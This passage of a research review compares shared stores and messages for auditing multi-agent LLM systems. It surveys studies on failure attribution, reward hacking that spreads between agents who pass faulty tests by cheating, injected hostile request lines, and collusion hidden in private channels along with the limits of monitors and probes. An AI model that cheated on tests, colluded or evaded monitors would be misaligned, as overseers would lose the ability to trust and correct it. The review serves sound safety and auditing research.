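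An experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues shows how useful an open store can be and how little it records. Four agents each had a short arithmetic task and a store that the instructions presented as the agent's own. Two of the tasks were halves of one calculation. When the agents actually shared one store, the two agents with those tasks both answered correctly in 49 of 50 runs in one implementation and 47 of 50 in another. When each agent had a private store with the same commands, no run succeeded.

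The store showed the names of its entries but not which agent wrote them. In one run, two agents with unrelated tasks both saved a result as "eighth_term", and the second agent's 77 replaced the first agent's 52. The first agent later read 77, decided it was wrong and submitted 52, a clear case of an agent reading another's entry without using it. The final contents of the store would show none of this, and the researchers know about it only because their own software logged every operation and the agents' reasoning.

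### How PatchBoard works

*PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and Wang, 2026) describes a much stricter store. The agents share a JSON document, a text file of named fields, and only a program called the kernel can change it. The kernel contains no language model, so it always makes the same decision about the same edit.

At the start of a task, an agent called the Architect writes a blueprint. The blueprint specifies the document's fields and their types, which fields each worker agent may read and write, how much text each worker may receive, and which changes should wake which worker. The kernel rejects malformed blueprints.

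When a change wakes a worker, the kernel gives it a view, which is an excerpt from the document limited to the fields it may read. The worker replies with a proposed edit in JSON Patch, a standard notation for changes to JSON documents. It can add or replace values, but by default it can't delete them. The kernel then makes five checks:

1. The edit follows the notation and uses only permitted operations.
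2. The worker has permission to write to every field it wants to change.
3. The edit works when the kernel tries it on a temporary copy of the document.
4. The resulting document fits the schema, meaning that it has the required fields and the right type of value in each.
5. The change satisfies the blueprint's invariants, which are rules that must always hold.

If the edit passes, the kernel saves it and logs the worker's identity, the event that woke the worker, a hash of the worker's view, the edit and a hash of the new document. If the edit fails, the document stays the same, but the kernel still logs the attempt and the reason for rejecting it.

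The hash of the view records what the worker read. It doesn't contain the text itself, but an auditor can rebuild the document from the earlier log entries, construct the view by the kernel's fixed rules, and confirm that its hash matches the recorded one.

### The wrong revenue figure in PatchBoard

Suppose the Collector, the Checker and the Writer use PatchBoard to prepare their summary of the company's accounts. The blueprint gives the document three fields: "reported", which only the Collector may write, "checked", which only the Checker may write, and "summary", which only the Writer may write. A change to "reported" wakes the Checker, and a change to "checked" wakes the Writer. The log might then look like this:

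| Entry | Worker | Figures in its view | Proposed edit | Kernel's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collector | None | Set "reported" to 4.2 million | Accepted |
| 2 | Checker | Reported: 4.2 million | Change "reported" to 2.4 million | Rejected, no permission |
| 3 | Checker | Reported: 4.2 million | Set "checked" to 2.4 million | Accepted |
| 4 | Writer | Reported: 4.2 million, checked: 2.4 million | Set "summary" to "Revenue was 4.2 million" | Accepted |

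An auditor can now answer all three original questions. The Collector wrote the wrong figure, and the Checker's correction didn't erase it. The Writer's view contained the correction, so the Writer ignored or misread it. The entries also show the order of events.

The same error could have another cause under a different blueprint. If a change to "reported" triggered the Writer as well as the Checker, the Writer might run first, with only 4.2 million in its view. The Architect's rule would then be at fault, and this would also be visible in the log.

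The published version of the kernel calls one worker at a time, so the document can't change while the Writer is working. If developers let workers run in parallel, the Writer could guard against changes by putting a test in its edit:

```
[{"op": "test",    "path": "/checked", "value": null},
 {"op": "replace", "path": "/summary", "value": "Revenue was 4.2 million"}]
```

The first line requires "checked" to still be empty. If the Checker has filled it in the meantime, the test fails and the kernel rejects the whole edit. Khan's server does a similar version check, but here the worker has to include the test in its edit.

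None of the five checks stops entry 4, because the summary is text in a field that the Writer may change. The developers could have given the summary a separate field for the revenue figure, with an invariant that it must equal "checked", but somebody would have had to think of that rule before the run.

### Does the kernel help the agents succeed?

Zhang and colleagues tested PatchBoard on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean apple on a dining table. They ran each system five times on each of 126 tasks, for 630 episodes per system. Every system used the same model, Qwen-plus, and had at most 20 actions per episode.

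| System | Episodes solved | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBoard | 533 | 84.6% | 45,500 |
| Flock | 388 | 61.6% | 64,200 |
| LangGraph | 194 | 30.8% | 368,300 |

Flock is a blackboard framework in which agents publish typed items. The version built with LangGraph, a framework for agent workflows, had a supervisor that consulted a planner, a critic and an agent that chose actions. Zhang and colleagues describe communication in this version as message passing through tools.

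The 54-percentage-point lead over message passing cannot be attributed to shared state alone, because the systems also differed in their roles, the number of model calls and the amount of text each agent received. The figures imply that LangGraph used about 113,000 tokens per episode, compared with about 39,000 for each of the other two, so the 60-second limit per episode may have hurt it more.

Other tests in the same study are more informative. PatchBoard solved more episodes than two simpler blackboards, one using plain text and the other structured JSON, so shared memory alone doesn't explain its results. Removing the checked edits and schema more than doubled the tokens used per success. Removing the limited views lowered the success rate about as much as removing the checked edits and schema did. Views limited to 1,000 characters, the smallest limit tested, gave the best results. Some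 of PatchBoard's advantage therefore seems to come from giving each agent less to read, which a message-passing system could also do.

### Faults that the kernel stops, and falsehoods that it doesn't

Zhang and colleagues also inserted 200 faults of each type into each system. For the first four types in this table, the percentages show the share of faults that got into the shared state, so lower is better. For loops, the percentages show the share that the system stopped.

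| Fault | Plain blackboard | Structured blackboard | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong field or type | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Unauthorized write | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |
| Repetitive loop stopped | 12% | 39% | 96% |

The structured blackboard kept out most of the malformed edits but only about half of the unauthorized ones. A schema describes what a document should look like, so it doesn't catch a well-formed edit by the wrong agent. Stopping such an edit requires a rule about who may write where and a reliable way to identify the writer, and PatchBoard has both. Its three zeros are expected, since the kernel checks for exactly these faults and any other result would have meant a bug.

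False claims are harder for the kernel to reject. In the revenue example, 4.2 million and 2.4 million are both positive numbers of the right type, and the Collector is allowed to write either, so the kernel has no basis for rejecting the false one. It would need to compare the figure with the accounts, and many claims in ordinary prose have no source that a simple program could check.

A second test supports this. On 240 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, all three systems had similar accuracy, and Flock made the fewest unsupported claims. PatchBoard's log would still help an auditor trace which agent introduced a false claim and which agents saw it afterwards. But Zhang and colleagues measured success, cost and contamination, and did not test whether auditors with this log find errors faster or more reliably.

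### A memory service in real use

PatchBoard creates a new document for each task. Companies also use shared memories that many agents search over weeks or months. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, identify four ways such a memory can fail. They used a program called ArgusFleet to test their own commercial service, MemClaw, for each of these failures.

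| Failure | What happens | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized leakage | An agent receives a memory it shouldn't have access to | Searches returned the memory in 72 of 164 cases where they shouldn't have |
| Stale propagation | An agent keeps getting outdated information after a change | Agents on the writer's team found new facts in 117 of 120 cases |
| Contradiction persistence | Two conflicting facts both remain current | In all 90 cases where the service accepted both facts, it marked the older one as outdated |
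| Provenance collapse | Nobody can trace a memory to its source | All 50 four-step chains led back to the right writers |

The first result is hard to reconcile with another of their tests, in which agents from other teams searched for new facts 80 times and never found one. Margalit and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Margalit and colleagues also found a more serious gap. Besides searching, an agent could fetch a memory directly if it had the memory's identifier. The server determined which agent had made the request but checked only that it came from the right customer, so an agent without the necessary rights could read another team's memories. This is a failure of complete mediation, because the service applied its access rules to searches but not to direct fetches. After the researchers reported the gap, the service's operators fixed it, and all 36 further attempts to exploit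 it failed.

Before looking for contradictions, MemClaw rejects new memories that are nearly identical to existing ones. In the contradiction test, it rejected 206 of 400 writes this way. Some were probably true duplicates, because the test's sentences were similar. But a correction often resembles the statement it corrects. If the memory contains "Revenue was 4.2 million" and the Checker submits "Revenue was 2.4 million", the service might discard the correction as a duplicate. An auditor who had only the stored memories would conclude that the Checker missed the error. A log of rejected writes, like PatchBoard's, would prevent this mistake.

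In the provenance test, MemClaw kept the source labels correctly, but the test program itself had labelled each memory with the one it came from. A real agent might name the wrong source or leave one out, as GPT-4o mini often did in Khan's tests, so even a perfect chain of labels shows only where the agents said their information came from.

Margalit and colleagues point out that they were evaluating their own service, used a single customer account and had no other system for comparison. The study therefore can't show how much better the governed store was than an open one. But it shows that a written access policy is weak evidence of what a store actually does, and that an auditor should test every route into the store.

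### Are shared stores easier to audit than messages?

*Beyond Text-Passing*, a position paper from an ICLR 2026 workshop, argues that coordination by passing text fundamentally limits consistency, efficiency and auditability. It proposes that agents instead share three structures: a world model with typed fields and invariants, a dependency graph, and a budget. It offers this design as a blueprint for others to build on.

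PatchBoard comes close to the first of these structures, and its log is easier to audit than a long conversation. But a plain blackboard is also shared state, and it let in most of the injected faults. The proposal compares well-organized shared state with unorganized messages, but messages can also have typed fields and list the earlier messages they rely on.

A shared document has a single current version, so an auditor doesn't have to work out which copy each agent had. This advantage is harder to reproduce with messages. But a shared document can lose its history when agents overwrite it, as the plain shared file did in the original revenue example.

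Shared structures also don't have to be text. *Beyond tokens* (2026) reviews systems in which language models exchange their internal numerical states, and concludes that text remains valuable for oversight. Even if a store of these states recorded every author and version correctly, an auditor might still be unable to read its contents.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of the two media. Its system, ScaleMAS, is a shared store to which agents can only add entries. Each entry lists the earlier entries and documents it builds on. The store rejects an entry that refers to something that doesn't exist or doesn't explain what each reference contributed. Agents find entries by searching, and each search returns only a limited number.

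On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research in a large collection of web pages, eight ScaleMAS agents using Claude Sonnet 5 answered 79.8% of the questions correctly, while eight agents that sent all their work to each other got 73.0%. With a smaller model, eight ScaleMAS agents got 60.0%, while 16 agents that each read a shared blackboard in full got 26.0%. The amount of computing was similar within each comparison.

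ScaleMAS did better than both message passing and another form of shared state. In a task where agents looked for contradictions in software manuals, the smaller model never found more than 7% of them with either of the other two designs. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the amount of text each agent had to read, which grows with the size of the group in both of those designs. How much each agent reads seems to matter more than whether the agents use messages or shared state, as it did in PatchBoard.

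The references are the most useful part of ScaleMAS for an auditor, who can follow them from a wrong answer back to the evidence. However, entries have no author field, so a developer who wants to audit the system would have to record each entry's author separately. The agents also declare the references themselves, so the references have the same weakness as MemClaw's labels.

### Messages with types and checks

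A fair comparison with PatchBoard would need messages that go through similar checks. Several experiments have tested such messages, though not against shared state.

Fixed fields alone did not consistently preserve restrictions better than free text in *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a study of summaries that one agent writes for the next. The original conversations contained facts that the next agent needed, along with restrictions such as "do not include in the final report". A language-model judge scored how well the restrictions survived, from 0 (all lost) to 1 (all kept). With GPT-5 mini, free text scored 0.98 and a typed schema 0.94. With DeepSeek-R1-32B, free text scored 0.78 and the typed schema 0.83.

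Length had a much larger effect. When the summary was limited to 25 words, the scores for restrictions fell to 0.69 and 0.58, while the scores for the facts stayed above 0.97. A complete log of such messages would therefore still mislead an auditor. If the last agent reveals a secret, the auditor would see in the log that it received the secret without any restriction, and would find the original restriction only in the earlier agent's transcript.

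Wang and colleagues then gave each fact a field listing who was allowed to see it, and filled it in correctly by hand. Neither of the two main models leaked anything in its 48 outputs. When the researchers reversed the contents of the field, one model leaked in 44 of its 48 outputs and the other in 38. The format was the same both times, so the protection came from the correct information in the field.

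In some scenarios, the agents passed on the conversation through a shared memory instead of an ordinary summary. The agents preserved restrictions slightly better in these scenarios, with scores of 0.98 against 0.94 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 against 0.88 for DeepSeek. But the scenarios also differed in content, so the shared memory may not have caused the improvement.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested messages with checks much closer to PatchBoard's. An orchestrator agent reads a request, such as one for a payment schedule, and passes its requirements to two workers and a merger, which makes the final decision. In the strictest version, the orchestrator quotes each requirement and translates it into a rule that a program can evaluate, for example that two settings must total at most 10. The program drops any quote that isn't in the request. It then signs the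 list cryptographically, checks the signature on arrival, and tests the final decision against every rule. If the decision breaks a rule, the merger gets one chance to repair it. If the repair fails, the system refuses to act.

The table gives the share of runs in which the system made a decision that violated the original request. The model was Qwen3-8B, and each cell covers 48 runs.

| Form of the message | No attacker | Attacker changes a requirement in transit |
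|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 91.7% |
| JSON with fixed fields | 56.2% | 91.7% |
| JSON, with a language model checking the decision | 18.8% | 52.1% |
| List of rules, with a program checking the decision | 14.6% | 79.2% |
| The same list with a signature | 14.6% | 0% |

As in the previous study, fixed fields alone made little difference, and most of the improvement came from checking. But the system often improved by refusing to act. Without an attacker, JSON and the signed list both led to a correct decision in 43.8% of runs. The signed list mainly replaced wrong decisions with refusals.

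When there was no attacker, two somewhat larger models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, violated the request in 2.8% and 8.3% of runs with plain JSON, compared with 11.1% and 16.7% with the signed list. The orchestrator sometimes translated a requirement wrongly, and the program then enforced the wrong rule. For these models, the signature was useful only against tampering.

Chen and colleagues also added one hostile line to the request before the orchestrator read it. Violations with the signed list rose to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. In every violation, the list was already wrong when the program signed it. PatchBoard had the same limit with false claims, and it has little to do with the medium. An additional check before signing blocked all the violations in this test, but also rejected between 11.1% and 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the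 model.

Some checks test a message's content as well as its form. In *MASBench* (2026), agents in a simulated warehouse exchange structured messages, and the software rejects any with invented quantities or unsupported coordinates. It can do this because it has evidence to compare them with. A shared store with access to the same evidence could apply the same test.

In these results, message passing and shared state differ mainly in how they are exposed to tampering. A message may pass through other agents or programs that can alter it, so it needs a signature or a trusted route. PatchBoard's workers get their information directly from the kernel, so no intermediary can alter it, but they all depend on the kernel being secure.

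### The missing experiment

Taken together, these studies cover every combination of medium and validation, but no single study compares them all on the same tasks:

| | Few or no checks | Checks by a program |
|---|---|---|
| Shared state | PatchBoard's plain and structured blackboards | PatchBoard, MemClaw |
| Messages | Free text and JSON in Chen and colleagues' study | Chen and colleagues' lists of rules |

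The main weakness of the evidence is that none of these experiments changes the medium while keeping validation the same. PatchBoard and its blackboards use the same medium but differ in validation. PatchBoard and the LangGraph system differ in both, so it is unclear which difference caused the gap in their results. The experiments on messages vary the format or validation of messages but do not include shared state. *CypherMAS* (2026) has agents use the same tool to send either prose or fixed fields, and *OneVoice* (2026) compares messages with no schema, with a schema, and with a schema plus a program that sends errors back for repair.

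A fair experiment would run all four combinations with the same model, tasks and roles. In the two versions with checks, a single kernel would apply the same rules about permissions, types and invariants to edits before saving them to the document and to messages before delivering them. Both versions would log the same things, including rejected attempts and a hash of everything each agent received. The agents would also get about the same amount of text, since that had a large effect in PatchBoard and ScaleMAS.

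The two versions should not be too similar. If every message went to every agent, and each agent kept an identical copy of the document, the experiment would compare a system with itself, much as Lauer and Needham's duality suggests. Messages should go only to the agents that the sender names, and each agent should work from what it has received. The experiment could then measure the effects of the medium, such as how often agents miss information or act on an old copy.

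The experiments should measure auditability as well as task success. The researchers could plant errors whose origin they know, like the Collector's 4.2 million, and give auditors only the logs. The auditors would have to identify who introduced each error, which agents had received a correction, and the order of events. Their accuracy and the time they needed would be a direct measure of how auditable each design is.

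The researchers could test whether an item affected an agent by borrowing a method from *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026). In that method, an agent receives the real message from another agent, no message, or a neutral placebo in the same format, with everything else unchanged. In teams of four, on tasks the agent could have completed safely without help, the real messages increased safety violations by 16.4 percentage points over the placebo. The same substitution would work for an entry in a shared document.

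The experiment would also need many repetitions. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared a system for sharing information between agents with no coordination and found no detectable effect. Running one of the four versions twice under identical conditions would show how large a difference can arise by chance. If the two checked versions differed by no more than that, developers could choose the medium for other reasons, such as cost, and focus on the checks and the log.

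## Experiments: tracing failures to agents and detecting collusion

Researchers have often run a simpler version of the auditing test proposed above, called failure attribution. They give a program, usually a language model, the record of a failed run and have it name the agent responsible and the step where the run went wrong. These studies don't compare messages with shared state, but they show how well auditors do with a fairly complete record and what else they need.

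### Naming the agent and the step

Much of this work builds on two projects from 2025. One is MAST, a taxonomy of how groups of language-model agents fail. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) summarizes MAST as showing that much of this failure comes from coordination between agents, not from any single model. An auditor who checks each agent's work separately would probably miss many such failures.

The other project, Who&When, is a benchmark of 184 recorded failures, each labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The decisive step is the earliest one that, if corrected with the earlier steps left unchanged, would have made the run succeed. The best accuracy at the time was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

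A single label can omit an agent that contributed to the failure. In the revenue example, suppose the Checker caught the Collector's error, and the Writer received the correction but ignored it. The summary would have been right if the Collector had reported 2.4 million in the first place, so the Collector's report is the earliest decisive step. The label would therefore name the Collector and omit the Writer.

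### Checking how agents used what they received

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly identifies Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. A later agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error reaches the final answer. A record of who received what would connect the answer to both steps but would not show which one introduced the error.

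Their method, BLADE, therefore examines how each agent used its sources. It relies on Jev, a model that answers multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of writing text, and works in three stages:

1. For each step in the trace, Jev estimates which earlier step it depended on, repeated, contradicted or repaired. These are four separate questions, each with "none" as an option, and BLADE keeps every link with a probability of at least 0.3.
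2. BLADE takes up to two of the likeliest sources for each step, and Jev judges how the step used them. An agent may have used a source faithfully, introduced an error (for example, by misreading the source or adopting a claim without checking it), passed on an existing error, or repaired one.
3. Jev reads the whole trace together with these findings and picks the decisive step. It may pick any step, including one with no finding against it, because some errors have no effect on the outcome and the second stage can miss others.

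Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs from Who&When and a later benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose creators inserted errors into the runs. BLADE identified the right step in 57.6% of cases and the right agent in 66.8%, averaged over five groups of runs. The best averages among seven other methods were 52.0% for the step and 64.0% for the agent.

For four of the groups, they also measured how much each kind of evidence contributed. The table gives the share of runs in which Jev named the right step.

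| Evidence | Hand-built teams, natural errors | Generated teams, natural errors | Magentic-One, inserted errors | DyLAN, inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace only | 24.1% | 50.0% | 78.7% | 52.6% |
| Trace, likely dependencies and task requirements | 27.6% | 51.6% | 78.4% | 53.9% |
| All of these and the findings on use | 31.0% | 54.0% | 80.9% | 56.6% |

The dependencies helped a little in three groups and not at all in the fourth, while the findings on use helped in all four. But these gains are small compared with the differences between groups. Jev found the right step in 80.9% of the Magentic-One runs where researchers had inserted the error, but in only 31.0% of the runs by hand-built teams, which used the same system. The runs may differ in other ways, such as length, but an experiment with planted errors probably overstates how well auditors would do with real ones.

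A finding of misuse is also weaker evidence that a decision was the decisive step when the errors are natural. In the Magentic-One runs with inserted errors, 59.5% of decisions with such a finding were the decisive step. In Who&When, where the errors are natural, 11.9% were, compared with 5.2% of decisions without a finding.

While preparing the data, Guo and colleagues found a much simpler way to identify the inserted errors. Magentic-One keeps a ledger of the instructions that its lead agent gives. In 636 of 811 runs, only one event differed from its ledger entry, and that event was the inserted error. They removed the ledger to keep the test fair, but an auditor would want to have it. Comparing two records of the same instruction is an easy way to detect a change made between them. It can't detect a mistake by the agent that gave the instruction, because both records would contain the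 mistake.

BLADE needs a trace with the full text of every step and, to name an agent, a record of who took each step. The trace doesn't record dependencies between steps, so BLADE has to guess them. A message log would narrow the guess to messages the agent had received, and a shared store could narrow it to what the agent had read by logging each read with its version number. If the agents share a plain file, the trace may not include the text an agent read. With either medium, the second stage still needs a model to judge a step by comparing what went into it with what came out.

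### Recovering authorship from the final text

Sometimes an auditor has no trace, only a finished document that somebody copied into a report or an email. For these cases, *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which stores the evidence of authorship in the wording.

Each agent has a secret key. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from a list of probabilities, and the method shifts these probabilities slightly in a pattern that depends on the agent's key and the preceding tokens. Over a long enough passage, the agent's choices fit its own pattern better than chance would predict. An auditor who has all the keys scores a window of *w* tokens against the pattern of each agent *a*:

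*f*(*t*, *a*) = (*x*ₜ(*a*) + *x*ₜ₊₁(*a*) + … + *x*ₜ₊*w*₋₁(*a*)) / *w*

Here *x*ⱼ(*a*) measures how well the token at position *j* fits the pattern of agent *a*. The auditor moves the window through the text and marks a boundary between passages wherever the leading agent's margin over the others shifts. It then attributes each passage to the agent with the best score.

In texts by four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the text but no keys, assigned at most 32.1% correctly. Two older watermarking schemes, adapted for this task, reached 74.4% to 84.2%, so the benefit comes more from having a hidden signal than from this particular one. The method's signal did not measurably reduce the agents' accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

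Nian and colleagues also tested failure attribution on the Who&When transcripts with the agents' names removed. Three standard methods named the right agent in at most 4.2% of cases. With the hidden signal, accuracy rose to between 21.5% and 24.5%, still well below the 33% to 54% achieved when the names were left in.

This method supplies a write record, so it would be most useful for shared documents that mix several agents' prose, since messages usually carry a sender's name already. The method would not help with the revenue file, because the Checker changed only two digits, far too little text for a statistical pattern. It also doesn't show who read what, and the order of the passages may not match the order in which the agents communicated. It works only if all the agents cooperate when they write, and heavy rewriting gradually removes the signal.

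### Signed messages and degrees of responsibility

Audita, Du and Chen's system, requires a much richer record. They designed it for accidents involving robots under the command of language models, after which the manufacturer, the software provider and the factory operator may all blame each other. Every message has five parts:

*m* = (*a*, *π*, *C*, *φ*, *σ*)

Each message contains its author, its content, citations of the earlier messages that the author acted on, the author's intended effect, and a digital signature. A recorder seals the messages at regular intervals so that any later change can be detected. The citations replace BLADE's guesses about dependencies with the agents' own statements.

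After a harmful outcome, Audita follows the citations back from it and collects the messages with valid signatures. It drops any command whose effect never reached the outcome, such as one that a safety lock blocked. It then looks for minimal sets of messages that would have prevented the harm if they had been removed, or if they were required but missing, had been sent. It reruns the system to confirm each set. Finally, it checks whether each agent broke one of its assigned duties. Audita finds an agent culpable only if the agent both broke a duty and contributed to the harm.

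An agent's responsibility for its part in a cause has a degree between 0 and 1:

*ρ* = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|)

*X* is the set of messages that make up the cause, and *W* is the set of other facts that must stay fixed for the change to make a difference. If two commands would each have caused the accident alone, removing one changes nothing. Both commands together are then the cause, so *X* has two members, *W* is empty, and each command gets a degree of 1/2. In the revenue example, correcting either the Collector's report or the Writer's summary would have been enough, so each agent would get a degree of 1. The degrees are not shares of the blame and don't have to add up to 1.

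Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of agents that solved school mathematics problems. They measured the total difference between the reported degrees of responsibility and the true ones. The error was 0.159 for Audita without access to the correct answers and 0.589 for a language-model judge. The comparison is biased towards Audita because the "true" degrees follow the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses. In 95% to 98% of the failures, a solver had made a mistake and the agent that combined the solvers' answers had a duty that would have prevented the harm, so a label that blamed only one agent would have been incomplete.

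The simulated robot accidents give clearer evidence. In the 300 cases where nobody was at fault, Audita blamed nobody, while language-model judges named a culprit every time, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Two other scenarios had identical messages, but in one, a lock had stopped the second command from having any effect. No method that reads only transcripts can tell them apart, so an auditor sometimes needs a record of events in the world as well as the agents' messages.

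Audita loses most of its advantage when it has only an ordinary log. On Who&When, which has no signatures and doesn't allow reruns, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for three language-model judges. Exact reruns also require models that the auditor can run under fixed conditions. If a model is available only through a company's interface, repeated runs can give only statistical support.

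Audita assumes that agents influence each other only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination to other channels, Audita could not detect 0.157 of the responsibility, although it still didn't assign any agent too much. A shared store could satisfy this assumption if a server recorded every write as a signed entry with citations, much as ScaleMAS requires references.

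In either design, an agent might omit a citation, as with ScaleMAS's references, and tracing back from the outcome could then miss a message. A server log of what agents read would limit this problem.

### Finding out who was exposed

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much can depend on such a log. In its 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that an agent could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. In the team experiments, agents shared a file containing each teammate's previous code, labeled by whether it had been accepted.

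Agents that worked alone cheated in 7% of cases. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the shared file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, and one agent in each network was designed to cheat in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

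This comparison was possible because the experiment fixed whose code each agent would see. If the same 256 agents had used one open folder with no log of reads, an auditor could still have every submission, with its author and time, and would see the cheating increase from round to round. But the auditor could not tell which agents had seen a cheat, so the 44% and the 2% would merge into one overall rate. The write record would look much the same whether the cheating had spread or the agents had discovered it independently. Treating every earlier cheat as a possible source of every later one would only bring back dependence explosion.

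Comparing the agents' code would not fill the gap either. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code, so a search for copied passages would have found nothing.

What an agent reads can still influence it after the task ends. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases, even though the shared file was now empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first file had also been empty, and 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. This is another reason for a read record to include everything an agent has read so far, which is what Khan counted.

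Seeing honest work can also lead agents to cheat. In one test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty file. An auditor who checked only whether agents had seen others cheat would miss this.

Rejecting bad work is not enough if other agents can still read it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file also cheated. PatchBoard logs rejected edits but keeps them out of the shared document, which should prevent this as long as the worker agents can't read the log.

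The rates depend heavily on the model. The networks used only GPT-5.6 Luna, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests. Even in the networks, more than half of the agents with a cheating neighbour followed the rule. A read record would show which agents had been exposed to cheating, but not which of them cheated because of it.

### Measuring collusion from talk and actions

Agents collude when some of them coordinate to pursue a goal that conflicts with the group's task. Collusion is harder to trace than the spread of a mistake because the agents involved may try to hide it. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies collusion by routing all communication through a blackboard. The group's public channel and any private channels are both on the blackboard, so the researchers can read all of them.

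The agents do tasks with a numerical score, such as dividing up software jobs, scheduling meetings or moving patients between hospitals. The score splits into a reward for each agent. An agent's regret is the difference between the best reward it could have obtained by changing only its own choice and the reward it actually got. The coalition's advantage is then

advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

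For example, if two suspected colluders have regrets of 1 and 3, and the other two agents have regrets of 5 and 7, the advantage is 6 − 2 = 4. Separately, a language model reads the conversations and rates the signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

With both measures, an auditor can distinguish agents that plan to collude and benefit from it, agents that plan it but gain nothing, and agents that gain an advantage without any suspicious talk.

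In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents with ordinary cooperative instructions a private channel in addition to the public one. They ran it ten times with each of 19 models. The rating of the conversations rose by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there was no detectable effect on actions. An auditor would therefore have reported increased collusion from the messages alone but had no clear sign of it from the actions alone.

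How much of this talk was collusion is debatable. In Nakamura and colleagues' printed example, one agent tells the other which job it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which many people would call ordinary teamwork. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra room from the effect of secrecy. The researchers knew which two agents to examine, but an auditor often wouldn't.

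Nakamura and colleagues ran a test that is more directly useful to developers. They told two agents to maximize their joint reward and had a language model read the agents' private channel. Whenever the model found the pair dividing up jobs as a coalition, it reported this on the public blackboard. Across 40 paired runs, the coalition's advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. A message server that handles all the channels could support the same monitor.

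### Text monitors and activation probes

A monitor that can't read every channel may be able to examine the models' activations instead. Activations are the numbers that a language model computes while it processes text, and a probe is a small classifier trained on them. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) compared probes with monitors that read text.

Their agents formed committees of three to eight members, which discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 runs, one or more members had secret instructions to push for the option the evidence did not support. When there were several such members, they shared a private channel that the monitors couldn't read. The table shows how many of these attempts each monitor caught before the vote, with its threshold set to allow false alarms in 1% of the runs without collusion.

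| Monitor | What it reads | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | Public discussion | 10% and 25% |
| Two trained text classifiers | Public messages | 18% and 20% |
| Probe trained by an earlier published method | Activations | 6% |
| Mohsin and Rahman's strongest probe | Activations | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents' own decisions | Activations | 45% |

The 86% looks like a clear win for probes, but Mohsin and Rahman found three pitfalls in such results.

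**The vote reveals the collusion.** Researchers often measure monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a random case of collusion a higher score than a random honest case. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option reaches 0.990 after the vote but catches nothing before it. The two language-model judges score 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

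**Probes mostly detect the instructions.** Earlier tests compared agents told to collude with agents not told to, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the secret instructions. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions but refused. A published probe from the benchmark NARCBench could not distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Their version of AcMAS, another published detector, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Their own strongest probe separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the secret instructions and private messages from the text the model processed.

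In an audit, these probes mainly show that an agent read certain instructions. They provide much less evidence about whether it acted on them. A log of everything the agent received would provide the same information more simply, though it wouldn't help if an attacker bypassed the log or if training had put the goal into the model's weights.

**The public discussion contains little evidence.** In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that used each member's public position in every round, and it caught only 5% of the attempts. The text monitors therefore failed mainly because their record lacked the evidence they needed. A simple word-based classifier that could also read the agents' instructions and private messages caught 49%, compared with 20% for a similar classifier limited to public messages.

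The activations contain some information about what an agent decided. To isolate it, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions, let them choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on the difference. Its AUROC for distinguishing agents that colluded from those that refused was 0.73 even after they removed the instructions, compared with 0.61 for the strongest other probe. But it detected only 45% of the attempts to collude, and more training examples did not help.

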